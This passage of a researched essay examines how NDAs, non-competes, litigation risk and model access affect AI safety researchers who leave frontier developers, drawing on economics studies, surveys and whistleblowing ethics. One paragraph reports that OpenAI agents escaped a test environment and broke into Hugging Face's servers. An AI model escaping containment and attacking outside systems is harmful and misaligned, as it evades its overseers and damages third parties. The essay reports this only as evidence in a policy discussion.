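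On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the new design. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. OpenAI says that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

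A company that has just lost a closely guarded design has good reason to investigate, and disappearing messages make it hard for an honest employee to prove what she said. But colleagues could learn little from the reasons OpenAI gave the three. OpenAI told Tomek Korbak that the reason was how he communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was part of his job. It told Jasmine Wang that she had accessed an executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

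In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety leadership, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that if last month's normal conduct is now a reason for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. OpenAI replied in a statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described and would continue to be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations. He is hardly a neutral witness, and Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that an OpenAI executive, Morgan Dwyer, told a public hearing that the company had strong policies against retaliation. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to fire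 all three, because employees don't know what the three did. The fear could also affect people who want to leave. Someone who hopes to work at METR or Redwood would normally talk to people there before resigning, and those conversations might later look suspicious.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, without making clear what information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential,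 the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner thought the real cause of his firing was a memo criticising OpenAI's security, which he had shared with board members. He said the company had told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. If he described the document he sent out accurately, the planning date in it was not much of a secret. OpenAI had announced in July 2023 that it was giving his team four years to solve its problem, so anyone could work out roughly when the company thought it would need the answer. But a company can legitimately treat its internal plans as confidential even when outsiders could guess them, and an employee who sends them out without asking takes a risk.

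### Equity, access to models and delay

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so his criticism of that company runs against his financial interest. One critic rarely changes what a company is worth, but a researcher who needs the company's permission to sell her equity has a reason to stay on good terms with it. If she works at an organisation that evaluates AI companies, this is a conflict of interest, and she may be unable to end it by selling.

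Evaluators also depend on the companies for permission to see anything the public can't. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI then let METR's staff, and a Redwood employee working for METR, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much to show them. Mia Glaese, its vice-president for research and safety, wanted to withhold the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried METR would see too little.

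OpenAI later ran a trial in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside. Hindustan Times reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic has promised METR "employee-like access", but it too excludes model architectures because it considers the risk of a leak too high. OpenAI's researchers had wanted outside advice on that subject.

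The companies have some reason to worry. Homewood and colleagues note that an outside reviewer could learn about security weaknesses or pick up unwritten knowledge of how a company develops its models. They cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is only about twelve a year, but the theft of one frontier model could do far more damage than most of those incidents did. Homewood and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as logging which files reviewers open and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. These would let reviewers see more, but wouldn't settle what they could publish.

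This dependence gives a researcher who moves to METR a reason for caution that is separate from any contract she has signed. If she publishes something that her former employer considers confidential, the company can stop cooperating with her new colleagues without having to prove anything in court. It can plausibly say that it won't open its offices to people it doesn't trust. A non-profit therefore has to consider whether it will lose access to a company if it hires that company's harshest critic. This doesn't always decide the matter, since METR now employs Greenblatt.

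Non-compete clauses also make some researchers wait before they change jobs. British courts, unlike California's, enforce these clauses if their length and scope are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had non-competes with some of its British staff. The clauses typically lasted six months, or up to a year for some senior researchers, and DeepMind kept paying people while they waited. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about the restrictions.

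A paid year off is much better than a lawsuit, but AI changes so quickly that a researcher's knowledge may be out of date by the end of it. A non-compete clause limited to competitors shouldn't stop her from joining METR, which doesn't sell AI models. She might still wonder whether DeepMind's lawyers would treat a non-profit that works inside Anthropic's offices as a competitor, and she couldn't ask them without revealing where she was going.

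Most people who leave DeepMind go to competitors anyway. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki for the previous twelve months, when 25% of those who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Many of them presumably worked in California, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much the British clauses delay anyone. Ordinary notice periods also delay people. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security who left Google over the same military deal as Turner, expected to work out his notice from mid-June until August.

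### What a lawsuit would cost

These researchers mostly talk about dismissals, equity, publication review and access, and say little about lawsuits. But even a small chance of a lawsuit can affect their decisions, because the loss could be very large.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety researcher who joins a non-profit has a 2% chance of facing a trade-secret suit, that her defence would cost $1 million, and that she has $300,000 in savings. Her expected cost is $20,000, which she might accept for work she believes in, much as she accepts a lower salary. But if she is sued, her bill will be more than three times her savings.

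The 2% figure is probably too high. Apple has sued only about 0.5% of its former employees at OpenAI, even though OpenAI plans to compete with it. At 0.5%, the researcher's expected cost falls to $5,000, but a suit would still bankrupt her. She could probably settle early for much less than $1 million, but her former employer would likely ask her to promise limits on what she publishes, and she may have changed jobs in order to publish.

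A large developer can bear most of this risk for a recruit. OpenAI has defended the two former Apple employees, and $1 million is trivial for a company of its size. A non-profit with an assumed budget of $4 million a year would have to spend a quarter of it on one case, using money that donors gave for research. A researcher may therefore be better protected against a suit at a competitor than at an organisation that warns the public, although her old employer also has more reason to sue her if she joins a competitor.

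Non-profits could share the risk. If they paid $20,000 into a common fund for each of fifty researchers, it would hold $1 million, enough for one defence. With the same assumed 2% chance of a suit each, an average of one researcher would be sued. But if the risks are independent, there is about a 26% chance of two or more suits, so the fund would need a reserve or an insurer.

An organisation that is already in a dispute with a developer can find it hard to get insurance. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. OpenAI was then defending a suit in which Elon Musk challenged its plans to become a more conventional for-profit company. One recipient was The Midas Project, a small watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers refused to cover the group afterwards.

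Another was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. These were reasonable questions, since Musk owns a competitor and courts let the parties to a lawsuit seek relevant evidence from outsiders. Both groups said Musk did not fund them.

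But messages with former employees could contain much that is unrelated to Musk's money. A former employee who speaks to a non-profit in confidence, without revealing secrets, now has to consider that OpenAI's lawyers may later ask to read the conversation. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great.

### The people who moved and spoke anyway

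Many people have nevertheless left for independent work and published freely. *OpenAI Exodus*, a 2024 blog post, lists Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI to become research director at the Institute for Law & AI. It also reports that William Saunders, a member of the superalignment team, answered "no comment" when people asked why he had resigned that February. OpenAI later released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, which may be why he testified about the company before a US Senate subcommittee in September.

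People also move in the other direction. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, and Wang led a team at the British government's AI safety institute before she returned to OpenAI. A developer that sued people for joining such organisations would find it harder to recruit from them, which is a practical reason not to sue.

Turner didn't take a job with a competitor, and he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He published an opinion piece in The Guardian in September 2026, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Coxon considered a safety job at Anthropic before he resigned, but Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* quotes him saying even this "felt like being complicit in the race". He has since said he might write independent commentary or work for an auditing body,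 according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

On 5 October both men testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given up the most to be free to speak. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sent representatives after the council warned it could subpoena them.

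A list like this leaves out people who stayed quiet out of fear, so it can't show how many there are. The witnesses' warnings were also mostly general. Coxon told the council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." The Hugging Face attack is among the best public evidence for that view. Outsiders can discuss the agents' behaviour in detail largely because OpenAI allowed METR to investigate and publish.

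## What studies measure about NDAs, lawsuits and job moves

People who stay quiet out of fear are hard to count because they look the same as people who have nothing to say. Economists try to get around this by comparing states that changed a law with states that didn't, or by assigning contracts at random. No such study appears to cover AI researchers. The evidence comes from studies of employer reviews, inventors' patents, semiconductor companies and freelance recruiters.

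A contract keeps an employee quiet only if she knows about it, believes her employer might act on it, and decides that speaking or leaving isn't worth the risk. Most of the studies test only one of these steps.

### Speech after states limited NDAs

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) provides the best evidence on speech. It examines reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously, after California, Illinois and New Jersey began in 2019 to stop employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. Average ratings fell by about 5%, so an employer with 3.5 stars would have dropped to about 3.3. Workers wrote more negative reviews and made more complaints to federal agencies. They also became less likely to hide details about themselves when they criticised an employer, which is consistent with less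 fear of retaliation.

The main weakness is that the laws limiting NDAs also strengthened workers' protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues note in a later version. Some of the new criticism may have come from that protection, so a company that only rewrote its NDA might see a smaller effect.

*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after states limited NDAs, workplace safety and other conditions improved and employers filled vacancies faster. This is evidence against the possibility that ratings fell because workplaces got worse. The paper is an early draft, but the result makes sense if managers fix problems that their staff can talk about.

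Journalists also seem to have heard more. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared news about companies in states that weakened NDAs with news about companies elsewhere. The affected companies got more coverage, mostly about legal issues and social responsibility, and its tone became more negative. Share prices also reacted more strongly to these articles, so investors apparently thought they contained something new. The researchers couldn't see who had talked to the reporters, so they inferred the employees' role from the timing.

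The three results agree, but they are not independent confirmations because all three studies rely on the same kind of state law. States passed these laws soon after the #MeToo movement drew attention to harassment at work. If workers in those states were becoming more outspoken anyway, all three studies would overestimate the laws' effect.

In the version published in 2026, Sockin and colleagues argue that NDAs also hurt good employers, because job seekers can't tell good employers from bad ones. The same could happen in AI, where a company that handles safety concerns well can't easily prove it to recruits if former staff of every company say nothing. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*, most private employers in the United States now use NDAs or non-disparagement clauses, so few job seekers avoid this problem.

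### Clauses that no court would enforce

OpenAI's exit agreement seems to have worked as a threat although it was probably unenforceable. Studies of non-competes show that this is common.

In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) surveyed about 11,500 American workers. Those with a non-compete changed jobs less often, and those who moved were more likely to avoid competitors. This was true even in states where courts don't enforce the clauses. People with non-competes got about as many job offers as others, but many gave the clause as a reason for turning down an offer from a competitor.

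This association may not be causal, because employers don't assign non-competes at random. They are more likely to want one from an employee who knows something valuable, and she may also be better paid and have less reason to leave. But the reasons people themselves gave for refusing job offers are harder to explain away.

Many employees don't know the law. A review on the legal website Jotwell gives the figures from a later paper by Prescott and Starr. In states that enforce non-competes, about 75% of employees correctly believed that courts would enforce them. In states that don't, such as California, about 70% wrongly believed the same thing.

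In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told employees what the law was. The employees changed their beliefs and said they would be more willing to move, but an unenforceable clause still had some influence on their decisions. The experiment measured what people said they would do when they didn't have to face their employer's lawyers, so if anything it probably overstates how effective the information would be in practice.

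Some people will care about a void clause because a lawsuit costs money even if they win, or because, like Beth Barnes, they want a reputation for keeping agreements. Telling employees their rights is worth doing, but for these reasons it won't remove all of the fear. One Google DeepMind employee in Britain doubted that the company could enforce its lifetime ban on criticism, but worried about the ban's effect on other staff. According to IBTimes UK, the employee thought an unenforceable ban would be meant to "basically intimidate people".

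The strongest design in this literature is the field experiment in *Clause and Effect*. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. They randomly varied the pay, whether the contract had a non-compete, how long it lasted and how prominent it was. Because of this random assignment, differences between the groups can't come from the kind of person who signs a non-compete.

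Removing the non-compete increased recruiters' moves between the two competing firms by 30–57%, so if 10 in 100 would have moved with the clause, 13 to 16 would have moved without it. Recruiters' total earnings from the two firms rose by 12–16%. Many seemed not to know they had a non-compete until the firm contacted them after the job ended, so being reminded of the clause may matter more than having signed it. AI companies' exit interviews and legal letters may have a similar effect, since few people remember what they signed years earlier.

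The jobs in the experiment were tiny, though. The first task was screening résumés for at most an hour's pay. Someone with so little at stake can ignore a clause, or obey it without much thought. An engineer with a career and millions of dollars in equity would read the contract more carefully, but she also has far more to lose.

### Michigan's accident and the inevitable disclosure rulings

Michigan banned non-competes until 1985, when the state repealed the ban, apparently by mistake, while reforming its antitrust law. The repeal is useful to economists because it was not a response to what inventors were doing. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, by Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, used patent records to follow inventors from one employer to another. It compared the change in how often inventors switched employers in Michigan with the change in other states over the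 same period, a method called difference-in-differences, and accounted for the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy.

Michigan's inventors changed employers less often once courts could enforce non-compete clauses. The effect was larger for people who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many AI researchers do, presumably because most jobs that use their skills are at competitors. However, patent records only show a move if the inventor patents again at the new employer, so someone who left to teach or to work for a non-profit could go uncounted.

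*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) looked at technical workers in Michigan after the same change. These workers became more likely to switch industries, and those who switched earned less, probably because they could no longer use much of what they knew. A count of job changes alone would miss this loss in earnings, since these people did change jobs.

California already bans non-competes, so rulings on inevitable disclosure, the doctrine behind PepsiCo v. Redmond, are more relevant to AI. In *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, Png and Samila found that engineers' and scientists' mobility between employers within a state was 15% higher where the state's courts had ruled against the doctrine. If 100 in every thousand engineers would normally change employers in a year, 115 would do so in those states.

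The 15% figure is an association, and courts don't issue rulings at random. A state where engineers often change jobs will have more disputes about job moves, and perhaps judges who are used to them, so some of the 15% may predate the ruling.

Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, used patents to compare inventors in states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine with inventors in unaffected states. By their measures, innovation got worse in the states that adopted it. They tested whether this happened because people moved less and so combined fewer ideas from different companies, and found no support for that explanation. Companies seemed to be relying more on secrecy and less on patents. That is also a problem for the result, because inventions kept secret don't appear in patent data.

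Another reason, they suggest, is that inventors who can't easily leave have less incentive to impress other employers. AI safety researchers also publish partly to show people elsewhere how good they are. If legal risk made it harder for them to move, they might publish less, even if nobody had forbidden them to.

### A reputation for suing

The studies so far are about contracts and state law. *Reputations for toughness in patent enforcement* (Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, 2009) more directly addresses whether a company can deter people by suing. It studied US semiconductor companies, some of which had gone to court over their patents much more often than others.

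When an inventor changes companies, her new employer's patents often cite her old employer's patents more than before, a sign that she brought knowledge with her. Agarwal and colleagues found that this happened less when the old employer had a record of suing, especially if she had joined a start-up. Start-ups and small non-profits can't afford a long case.

In a follow-up, *More stars stay, but the brightest ones still leave*, Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal (2015) found that inventors at litigious companies were less likely to leave for others in the industry, but that the companies' litigiousness didn't deter the very best. The best inventors are probably worth so much to a competitor that it will accept the risk of a suit. A non-profit that wants the same person usually can't afford that risk.

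A problem with both studies is that companies that sue often may also differ from others in other ways. For instance, they may own more valuable technology and pay people more to stay. Citations are also a rough measure of knowledge, because a company that fears a patent suit has a reason not to cite the relevant patents even if it uses their ideas.

Patent suits are also an imperfect stand-in for trade-secret suits. A patent is public, so its owner can sue over its use without showing that a former employee revealed anything, and the defendant is normally the company that makes or sells the product. In a trade-secret case, the owner has to show how the secret got out, so it investigates the engineer, including her phone and cloud storage. xAI, for example, sued Xuechen Li personally before it sued OpenAI. These differences suggest that a trade-secret suit would frighten employees more than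 a patent suit does.

But independent invention is a defence to a trade-secret claim and generally isn't one to a patent claim, so an engineer who takes nothing can still land her new employer in a patent case if her colleagues develop the same thing themselves. Semiconductor companies with a reputation for suing over patents could therefore deter even careful people. The same companies may also have sued over trade secrets, and inventors may have been reacting to those cases. The patent studies give a reason to think that a reputation for litigation is a deterrent, but they can't show how large the effect would be at xAI or Apple.

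### Evidence that protection helps

Employers argue that they would invest less in research if staff could take the results elsewhere, and some evidence supports this. Ivan Png, who co-wrote the mobility study, found in 2017 that larger companies and those in high-tech industries spent more on research after their states adopted a standard trade-secret statute. Jessica Jeffers found the same year that established, knowledge-based companies invested more where courts enforced non-competes. But Mark Garmaise found in 2011 that stricter enforcement reduced companies' capital spending per employee, so even on investment the results conflict.

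More spending doesn't necessarily produce more invention. In *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2023, revised November 2025) used changes in how strictly states enforce non-competes and found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation. The loss was greatest for the most novel patents. The employer's argument depends most on the claim that protecting research produces more of it, and the evidence on non-competes now leans against that claim.

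The employers' argument has more support when it comes to sharing ideas. Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues studied a court ruling that strengthened some employers' rights to what their inventors create. They compared affected inventors with unaffected colleagues at the same company, a good comparison because both groups had the same managers and the same business. The affected inventors disclosed their innovations sooner. One likely reason is that an inventor who can't take an idea with her gains nothing by keeping it secret. Mark Meador of the FTC made roughly this argument when he defended non-competes as a way to encourage sharing, although the ruling concerned ownership of inventions and not a ban on working elsewhere.

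Those inventors were also less likely to leave, and those who did were relatively more likely to take a job outside the corporate sector. This is the closest these studies come to the case of a researcher who leaves a frontier developer for a non-profit. It could mean that strong employer rights push people towards universities and non-profits, where their old employer has less reason to object. But the share who take such jobs would also rise if the ruling only deterred moves to competitors. Suppose that 100 inventors leave in a normal year and 10 of them go to universities. If the ruling stops 30 of the others from leaving for competitors, the same 10 people make up 14% of those who leave instead of 10%.

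Employers also say that they would lose secrets without non-competes. Cowgill and colleagues found no leaks when they removed the clause, and their data were good enough to rule out even small effects. The recruiters did see confidential material about candidates and pay, but a list of candidates is worth much less than a new way to train a model, and a recruiter has less to gain by passing it on. The experiment gives AI companies a reason to doubt that they need non-competes, but it doesn't show that their secrets would be safe without them.

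In a review of the research for the Journal of Economic Perspectives, Starr concludes that widespread non-competes lower mobility, wages and innovation, and that less restrictive terms often protect companies well enough. He is not a detached reviewer, because he is an author of four of the studies described here, including the one on Glassdoor reviews. But economists who don't work with him found a similar effect on mobility in Michigan.

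If "less restrictive terms" means NDAs, a safety researcher gains only part of what an ordinary engineer does. She can change jobs, but the NDA limits what she can say afterwards.

### Surveys of AI companies' staff

According to Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, an early anonymous survey found that AI employees either didn't know how to raise concerns or feared retaliation if they did. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, ran the survey.

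They give three quotations but no sample size or percentages. One employee knew of no way to report to the government and thought that doing so "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company". This is the most direct published evidence that an NDA can discourage an AI employee from reporting to the government. The employee may have been partly right, because the federal immunity covers trade-secret claims but does not expressly cover breach of contract.

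It is still one person. Karl Koch, who co-wrote the paper, worked for the group that ran the survey, and the paper was written to win support for a bill in Congress. AIWI's *Call on AI companies*, a post from its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with insiders and reaches similar conclusions. But its quotation about expecting "subtle, indirect consequences" from official channels matches, word for word, one that Wilson and colleagues attribute to an AI employee. The two documents seem to rely on some of the same people, so they are probably not independent evidence.

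A newer survey by AIWI, developed with Coventry University, is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know about. The core questions take five minutes and are all optional, including the one about their employer. AIWI says it will publish a report.

Anyone who works at those companies can take part, so respondents will mostly be people who have heard of AIWI and care about whistleblowing, and they are more likely than their colleagues to have a concern. The most frightened employees may stay away, which would bias the result in the opposite direction, and there's no way to tell which bias is larger. AIWI also can't properly check that respondents work where they say. It plans to use trivia questions that only insiders could answer and to look for odd patterns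 in how people fill in the form. Looking for those patterns is in tension with its promise to collect no metadata, which a nervous employee might notice.

A survey like this can show what kinds of fear exist, but not how common they are. To measure that, researchers would need to start with a list of employees, such as the names on the companies' technical papers, invite a random sample and report how many replied. To let people answer without admitting anything, they could show half of them four harmless statements and ask only how many are true. The other half would also see "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because of my NDA". If the averages were 1.9 and 2.1, the estimate would be that about 20% of people had kept quiet. This method protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the true figure could be anywhere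 from about zero to 40%.

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 people at frontier developers, including senior researchers, signed a public letter in July 2026 as worries about AI grew. The count includes only people who were willing to sign, so it isn't a survey. Signing with 1,300 others is also much safer than signing alone, and it doesn't require revealing a secret. The letter is evidence that fear doesn't keep everyone quiet about their opinions, but it is little evidence of whether they would report a failed safety test.

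### How far the results carry over to AI researchers

Most frontier AI researchers work in California and already have the freedoms that inventors in Michigan lost, so the Michigan results show what these researchers would lose if they left California or its law changed. The results apply more directly to Google DeepMind's staff in London. The finding on void clauses also applies in California, although a researcher with a good lawyer is less likely to believe such a clause is binding than the average worker in a national survey.

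The Glassdoor study covers California, but a review is a poor model for a safety warning. A review takes a few minutes to write, and thousands of people could have written it. If only five people know the result of a test, the company can soon work out which of them talked. Those five are also well paid, so they can more easily hire a lawyer or live without a salary for a while, but they also have more equity to lose. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

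The small number of people also makes effects hard to detect. Suppose frontier developers employ 3,000 researchers and 2% of them, or 60 people, would leave for independent research organisations in a normal year. If legal fears cut that number by 15%, a figure borrowed from Png and Samila, 51 would leave. But a count of around 60 can easily vary by eight from year to year by chance, so nobody would notice the drop from the totals. Losing nine potential hires could still matter a great deal to organisations that may employ only a few dozen people each.

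OpenAI may have created a better test in May 2024, when it released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses. Former staff of other companies saw no such change that month, so researchers could compare how often each group publicly criticised their old employers before and after. The comparison would be imperfect because two of OpenAI's best-known safety leaders resigned the same month and press attention to the company surged. But it would measure the speech of former AI company staff, which studies of inventors or recruiters can't do.

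## The Right to Warn letter and the companies' own promises

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to be able to criticise the companies and, in some circumstances, to publish confidential information about AI risks without punishment.

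Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current employees and two former ones signed anonymously. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while working at a frontier developer. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

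The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They said NDAs stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company. They considered whistleblower laws inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks come from legal activity.

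### The four principles

The signers asked companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. Under the second, it would set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Under the third, it would let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

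Under the fourth principle, which goes furthest, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that nobody should reveal more than necessary, and that staff should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, staff would be free to go straight to the public, which gives a company a good reason to create the process.

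The signers did not say what counts as a failed process. A process might fail because nobody answers, or because the board studies the report and disagrees. If disagreement counts as failure, any employee can overrule the board, but if it doesn't, a company can satisfy the principle with a polite refusal. A more sensible test would be whether the people who received the report had the facts, the independence and the power to act on it.

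The fourth principle also lacks the third's exception for trade secrets. It therefore seems to let an employee publish a secret if she can't give the warning without revealing it, as with the OpenAI model design that left less reasoning for people to check. A company can agree to this for its own secrets, but it can't give up the rights of a customer or supplier whose secrets are in the same document.

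### When a promise of confidentiality gives way

An NDA is a promise to a company, and the people who might be hurt by the company's product never agreed to it. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1976, after a patient told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did so. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the victim, even if that means breaking the patient's confidence. AI researchers rarely face such a clear case, because they usually can't name a victim and nobody at the company intends any harm.

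In the early 1980s the philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions for whistleblowing, using the example of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. He thought an employee may go public if the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the company's internal channels, usually up to the board. She must go public if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will bring the necessary change and is worth the risk to her.

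Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in 1996 that De George's account rests on preventing harm, although many well-known whistleblowers prevented none. Roger Boisjoly, for example, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, did not testify about the decision to launch Challenger until after its seven astronauts had died. Davis based the duty to speak on complicity. On his account, an employee must reveal what she learned through her work if she voluntarily joined a legitimate organisation, believes it is doing serious moral wrong, and will contribute to that wrong through her work unless she speaks. Her beliefs must be justified and true.

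Neither philosopher requires the company to have broken a law, so both accounts can apply to AI risks that no statute covers. In the earlier example, the researcher's company lawfully plans to release a model with weak safeguards against helping with biological weapons. She thinks the release has a 1% chance of leading to an attack, and that an attack would kill 100,000 people.

It is more reasonable to apply De George's first condition to the expected harm, which is 1,000 deaths. Read literally, the condition fails because the release will probably do no harm, but by that reading an engineer would also have to keep quiet about a bridge with a one-in-ten chance of collapsing. De George's account permits her to go public once she has tried the internal channels, or as many as she has time for before the release. It probably doesn't require her to, because impartial experts could look at her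 test results and disagree about whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 0.001%, and she may doubt that publicity would stop the release.

Davis's account demands more of a researcher who did the testing herself. She has to show only that the release is seriously wrong, not that an attack will happen. Exposing people to a 1% chance of a massacre can be wrong even if no attack follows, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. If the company cites her tests as evidence of its care, her work contributes to the wrong and she has to speak.

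However, Davis's account places no such duty on a colleague from the advertising team who comes across the same results, although she knows just as much and the danger is just as great. This seems like a mistake, and De George's account avoids it. Davis better explains why some people resign over work they can't prove is dangerous. Jacob Coxon turned down a safety job at Anthropic because even that felt complicit, a reason close to Davis's argument.

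### Objections to going public

A warning can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. To prove that safeguards fail, a researcher might publish the prompts that defeat them, which anyone could then copy. If she leaked a model design, it could help a foreign government or a competitor with weaker safeguards, and she could never take it back. OpenAI gives national security as a reason for forbidding staff to reveal trade secrets, but it makes an exception for protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). The threat of espionage is real. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive discussions at the company.

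The researcher may also be wrong. Nick Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that when any member of a group can act alone, one person's mistake is enough to make the action happen. Suppose 200 employees know about a harmless test result, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the public must hear about it. If their judgements are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will leak it. Colleagues talk to each other, so their judgements aren't independent, but the risk still grows with the number of people who know.

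Trust inside the company would suffer too. If researchers could publish whenever they lost an argument, managers would show results to fewer people, and safety staff might be the first to lose access. People would also argue less frankly if they expected their messages to appear in a newspaper. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that their companies will become unmanageable, or that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

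These objections are strong against public disclosure but much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator or another recipient with the expertise to judge it. A regulator can examine the prompts without publishing them and ask the company for its side, so a mistaken report wastes some staff time but doesn't expose a secret. Researchers can also check their reasoning before they report anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. If such advice stopped nine out of ten mistaken leaks, the 87% chance in the example would fall to about 18%.

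But a regulator may understand the danger and have no power to stop a lawful release. Independent research organisations have even less power, and they often depend on the company for access. Only a change in the law or public pressure could then stop the release, and neither is likely if the public doesn't know about the danger. This is the best argument for the fourth principle. The argument applies to grave dangers that confidential recipients can't or won't deal with, and it justifies publishing only the information necessary to warn the public. If the researcher announces that the safeguards failed the company's own test, an attacker learns that the model is worth trying, but not how to defeat the safeguards.

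Executives may also overestimate how readily people go to the press. A journalist writing in Transformer, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, says that almost all of them had already tried an official channel without success. He meets only those who come to journalists, but they are presumably the people most willing to skip official channels.

### What the companies promised

OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the letter. It had also just formed a safety committee, but The Decoder noted that Sam Altman was a member, so a complaint about his decisions could have gone to him. He left the committee that September.

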